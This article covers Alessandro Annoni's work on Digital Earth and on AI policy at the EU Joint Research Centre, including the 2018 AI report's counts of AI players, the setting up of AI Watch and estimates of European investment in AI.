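They also worried about trust, since users often cannot see how an AI system reached its result. They noted that faked images were an old problem for maps, and showed a 2010 picture in Google Earth from which someone had removed several buildings. AI made such fakes much easier to produce. They supported transparency and human oversight, but pointed out that Digital Earth's data are global, while people in different places weigh privacy, fairness and other principles differently. They proposed that technical experts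 work with social scientists and people who know the local setting.

This is the fullest public statement on AI under Annoni's name since he retired, though it has many co-authors. Speaking for himself in a May 2023 interview in Guangzhou, reported by ISDE, he was optimistic about technology in general and said that advances in it allow people to do more for the environment.

### Is Digital Earth too broad to build?

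In 2008 Grossner and colleagues pointed out that nobody had described the whole of Digital Earth, and asked whether it was "one thing or many things". Without a description, engineers do not know what to build or when they have finished. Grossner had written the year before that a complete specification was "probably impossible". These critics wanted Digital Earth to succeed, and Goodchild co-authored both the 2008 criticism and the position paper of the same year.

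Grossner and colleagues suggested building a more limited system, a shared platform for geographic knowledge with separate programs for schools, scientists and governments. Others continued to use the term "Digital Earth" very broadly. *Digital Earth 2020* reviews literature that describes it as a research agenda, an information system, a metaphor and a national strategic asset, which two Chinese authors ranked with the atom bomb.

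In 2023, Annoni and colleagues thought some variety in definitions of Digital Earth was useful because it let people with different concerns work together. They compared Digital Earth to an octopus that changes shape with its surroundings. But they accepted that the lack of a shared definition led to duplicated work, and they proposed a new definition: a digital Earth, open to all, for sharing data, information and knowledge.

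This alone would fit many online atlases, so they added four conditions. A Digital Earth should be an open, collaborative system, serve its users transparently, work as a public good for a sustainable and fair society, and connect data and models from different sources. They believed these conditions were enough to recognise what is not a Digital Earth.

The conditions would probably exclude Google Earth, since a single company controls it and restricts commercial use. But they set no thresholds for openness or fairness, so two assessors could disagree about the same system. INSPIRE imposed specific legal duties, which gave the Commission's evaluators something to measure. Annoni and colleagues recognised part of this problem, and listed an engineering framework and a way to grade a system's maturity among the society's priorities.

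## The Digital Economy Unit and AI Watch

Under Annoni, the Digital Economy Unit studied the effects of digital technology, and from 2018 much of its work was on AI. In December 2018 several of its staff contributed to a long JRC report on the subject. The same month the unit began work on AI Watch, a service for tracking AI in Europe, although no official statistics suited the task.

### From spatial data to AI

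The unit continued its spatial data work and ran INSPIRE's websites. The European Commission's *INSPIRE Privacy Policy*, which cites a regulation of October 2018, names the unit as responsible for the personal data of the sites' users.

Members of the unit also worked on two projects about the social effects of digital technology. HUMAINT examined how algorithms affect people in criminal justice, jobs, child development and music. Digitranscope looked at who controls data and identified eight models of data governance in use or under discussion in Europe.

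In 2018 the Joint Research Centre launched a wider project on digital transformation and AI. Annoni presented it on 23 May, four weeks after the Commission published its AI strategy, at the JRC's first internal workshop on AI, where he also chaired the discussion of priorities. One aim was to find out who at the JRC was already working on AI. A survey drew replies from 108 people in 29 units. The talks covered subjects as different as customs fraud, flood reports on social media and tattoo recognition. Nativi, who edited the workshop reports, credited Annoni with inspiring the series.

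Blagoj Delipetrev, another member of the unit, worked on spatial data and AI at once, whereas Craglia and Nativi had moved from one to the other. At the second workshop, in July 2019, he presented software that learned to classify satellite images, and listed INSPIRE among the policies it could serve. The software could fill gaps in map data and detect changes that meant property maps needed updating. In 1997, Perdigão and Annoni had left such judgements about land cover to a human interpreter.

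### The 2018 report on AI

*Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Craglia (2018), is the JRC's main publication on AI from this period. The report has 20 authors from several units and two outside institutions. The JRC's catalogue lists them alphabetically, with the editor at the end, so Annoni's first position does not indicate how much he wrote.

The authors wanted to compare Europe with the USA and China, but AI was spreading across many industries and had no agreed definition, so official statistics could not track it. They used a method that Giuditta De Prato and colleagues at the JRC had developed for new technologies:

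1. Compile a dictionary of technical terms specific to AI.
2. Search patents, business registers, conference proceedings and records of research projects for those terms.
3. Count as a "player" each company, university or research centre that the search finds to be active in AI.
4. Map the links between players, such as joint research projects.

This produced about 35,000 players for the years 2009 to 2018. About 16,000 had taken part in research or innovation, and the other 19,000 were active only in industry.

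| Share of the world total | USA | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 28% | 25% | 23% |
| Players in research or innovation | 13% | about 25% | 42% |
| Players in industry only | 41% | about 25% | 7% |
| Start-ups | 45% | 27% | no figure |
| Firms with venture capital | 37% | 27% | 14% |

The USA had about 7,800 players in industry and 2,100 in research, a ratio of nearly four to one. China had about five times as many research players as industrial ones. Craglia and his co-authors put these ratios at about three and six because they compared percentages of two different totals.

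The summary's main claims about research and patents also don't match the analysis behind them. According to the summary, Europe produced more than 30% of AI papers in top journals, just behind the USA's 33%, and China had almost 60% of the world's patents. The chapter with the underlying analysis gives Europe's share of papers submitted to top conferences, and China's share of patent applicants, which was 57%. Submitting a paper is easier than getting it published, and a count of applicants gives every firm the same weight, however many patents it has.

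The count of players has a similar weakness, since it treats Google and a two-person start-up as one player each. The authors acknowledged that their research sources were all in English, which probably made China look smaller. Europe's share also depended on the United Kingdom, which had a quarter of the EU's players. Without it, the EU would have had about 19% of the world total, clearly behind China.

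In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models came from American companies. The best models that anyone could download were Chinese and were some months behind.

### The case for a European approach

Craglia and his co-authors wanted the EU to adopt AI in a way that was "human-centred, ethical, secure, and true to our core values", and did not think it had to win a race. The Joint Research Centre's *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was blunter, and placed a European "AI for society" between "AI for profit" and "AI for control", presumably meaning the USA and China.

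They considered European law an advantage in this. Their main example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which many people had opposed during its preparation but other countries were beginning to imitate. They compared it to high environmental standards, which they saw as an asset for later generations. The example supports only part of their case, because a law can influence other countries without helping European companies build better AI.

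Data was a harder problem. AI systems need large amounts of well-labelled data, and public bodies hold a great deal of it. INSPIRE was a precedent for sharing it, but the authors noted that open data could mostly benefit foreign companies with the means to exploit it.

They proposed that public bodies learn from internet companies. When a hotel puts a Google map on its website, the site requests the map from Google each time a visitor opens the page, and Google learns from every request. A public body could likewise offer its data through an interface that other programs can query, instead of as files to download. Denmark already did this with its official addresses. About 5,000 computer systems used the service, which received 1.5 billion requests in 2017. In 2023, Annoni and his co-authors made a related criticism of INSPIRE's reliance on downloads.

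### Annoni's views on AI

The best record of what Annoni said about AI while at the JRC is a set of undated slides for ITAPA, a Slovak congress on information technology in government. The date comes from ITAPA's *Program* (2018), which lists him at 10:30 on 13 November 2018 with a talk of almost the same title. Digital Watch's *Information Technologies and Public Administration (ITAPA) International Congress 2018* places the congress in Bratislava.

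In *Digital transformation and Artificial Intelligence*, Annoni called AI a big opportunity to improve people's lives and said Europeans should embrace it, "but not uncritically". He argued for a common EU approach because "no Member State can succeed alone". He said this approach should rest on European values, with systems that are "ethical & inclusive by design", and build on existing strengths in robotics and self-driving vehicles. He also wanted better data and more computing power, some of it close to the devices that collect the data.

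Much of this appeared in the JRC's report three weeks later, including the words "not uncritically". Annoni co-wrote the report, and the abstract of his talk said it would present the main findings of JRC research, so the slides show positions he was willing to present in public but not which of them he originated. The report differs in calling for algorithms that are ethical and *secure* by design, where Annoni had "inclusive".

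He named three kinds of risk, including bias in AI systems and their effect on human behaviour. He gave personal assistants as an example of the latter, saying that nobody yet understood their influence.

The third was jobs. He expected AI to affect them both for better and for worse, with uneven effects and a growing divide within countries. In the abstract of *Digital transformation and AI*, Annoni explains why this might be worse than earlier disruptions. Past technologies tended to change one industry and one part of the world at a time, so people who lost their jobs could look elsewhere. Digital technology affects every industry at once. If software replaces clerks in banks, insurers and town halls in the same few years, a clerk who loses a job has fewer places to look for another. The argument is plausible, but Craglia and his co-authors found that neither theory nor evidence on AI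 and jobs was yet conclusive.

Annoni's slides contain nothing about people losing control of AI. This is weak evidence of what he thought, because the programme gave him only ten minutes, but the omission fits the JRC's priorities at the time. The May 2018 workshop, whose closing session he led with Nativi, concluded that general AI, meaning systems with broad human-like abilities, was "more speculative" and could wait while the JRC concentrated on supporting policy. The December report put general AI several decades away, citing a 2016 US government document. Marek Havrda of the company GoodAI spoke on general AI at the same congress, about an hour after Annoni.

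### How AI Watch began

In its April 2018 strategy, the European Commission promised to monitor AI systematically, including how widely people used it and how it affected jobs. The Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published on 7 December, assigned this monitoring to AI Watch in a footnote. AI Watch was to supply the analyses needed to carry out the EU's AI plans and to develop indexes covering "all dimensions relevant for policy making". The plan also encouraged every member state to adopt an AI strategy by mid-2019 and provided for yearly checks on progress.

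Desruelle and colleagues credited the idea for AI Watch to staff at DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, "in particular" Juha Heikkilä and Cécile Huet, who thought of an AI observatory in 2018. Desruelle and colleagues also credited Annoni with a key role in setting up and launching AI Watch. His unit then did the research, in collaboration with DG CONNECT.

A steering group with representatives of all 28 EU member states met twice in 2019. It advised the Commission and checked what AI Watch had collected about each country, such as its national strategy.

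Annoni listed eight tasks for AI Watch in a talk at Ispra in November 2019. Most of the first results were methods or partial surveys.

| Task | First results |
|---|---|
| AI landscape | Online dashboard of AI players worldwide, 2009 to 2018 |
| Investment in AI | Estimate for 2018 |
| Evolution of the technology | Prototype database of how AI systems perform on standard tests |
| Uptake across the economy | Method for following selected industries over time |
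| Europe's share of the robotics market | Review of data sources and methods |
| National initiatives | Report on member states' strategies, February 2020 |
| AI in public services | Overview of current uses and first case studies |
| AI index | Plan for choosing indicators, with a first list |

### Six obstacles to measuring AI

Annoni gave the November talk to specialists in indicators and scoreboards, and one of his slides listed six "main challenges".

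There is no universal definition of AI, and Annoni said the subject was politically sensitive. A definition affects which companies count as AI companies, and so how well a country appears to be doing. AI Watch started from the definition of the EU's expert group on AI. Its researchers then used software to scan a large body of AI literature, and read 55 key documents from policy, research and industry, with definitions dating from 1955 to 2019. They produced a short classification of the field and a list of keywords, which they planned to revise. Researchers can use keywords to search thousands of records in the same way, but the search can miss a firm that uses AI without mentioning it and include one that mentions AI only in its advertising.

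AI Watch faced competition from other observatories that international organisations, countries and regions were setting up. It tried to cooperate with some of them, including ones in Germany and Milan. In February 2020, AI Watch and the OECD published the information they had jointly gathered about national strategies on both their websites.

**A "report tsunami".** Annoni put the number of reports at 400 a year, more than one a day. In 2018, Craglia and his co-authors had asked whether anyone needed another report, and answered that most existing ones served industrial or national interests. AI Watch could justify its own reports in the same way, though they also added to the total.

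Annoni did not explain the entry on political and media attention. He may have meant the pressure to produce figures before the methods were ready.

AI Watch had no suitable official data. Annoni thought a survey on AI might be possible in three years, around 2022. Until then, AI Watch had to use statistics that governments had collected for other purposes.

Annoni gave the effect of AI on jobs as an example of a subject with too much unreliable information. Published estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation varied widely, partly because researchers divided work into tasks and occupations in different ways.

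### Estimating investment in AI

AI Watch's researchers estimated investment in AI without a definition of AI or official data. Governments needed a figure because the Coordinated Plan had set an investment target, but the published figures disagreed.

The researchers treated AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, brings most of its benefits when other industries adopt it. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays must also train its staff and reorganise its work. They therefore counted what public bodies and companies spent on skills, data, product design and organisation, as well as on the technology itself. Their figures combine Eurostat data with two research databases on intangible investment, such as software and training.

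The EU's 28 members invested an estimated €7.0 billion to €8.4 billion in AI in 2018, or about €14 to €16 per person. Skills and labour accounted for 58%, and the largest item was the pay of AI specialists. Data, technology and infrastructure made up nearly 30%, and research and development, design, branding and organisation made up the remaining 12% or so. France, Germany and the United Kingdom together spent nearly half the total, but the Nordic countries and Ireland spent the most per person, at more than €35.

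The total depends heavily on what it includes. Without pay, training, data and equipment, it would be about €1 billion or less. The statistics also did not list AI spending separately, so the researchers had to estimate AI's share of broader spending. The method gave governments comparable figures for 28 countries, but only a direct survey could show how accurate the figures were.

Desruelle and colleagues found that Europe had reached 35% to 42% of the Commission's goal of investing €20 billion a year, but the EU was supposed to reach that level only during the following decade. The Coordinated Plan's nearer goal was €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020, an average of about €6.7 billion a year. Europe was slightly ahead of that pace if the Commission and AI Watch defined investment the same way.

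### The end of AI Watch

AI Watch ran until 2022, two years after Annoni left. Its last main reports included studies of national AI strategies and of AI in the public sector. Its dashboards on the AI landscape and on investment are still online, but their data have not been updated since 2020, according to the Commission's project page, which was last updated in May 2026.

The JRC's Scientific AI Hub took over as the main source for its AI research, which had grown beyond AI Watch's original tasks. The hub's site uses AI Watch's old web address and still carries the AI Watch name. *A hub for the JRC’s scientific research on Artificial Intelligence* presents studies of AI in particular industries and of AI skills in job advertisements, along with the JRC's scientific contribution to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.
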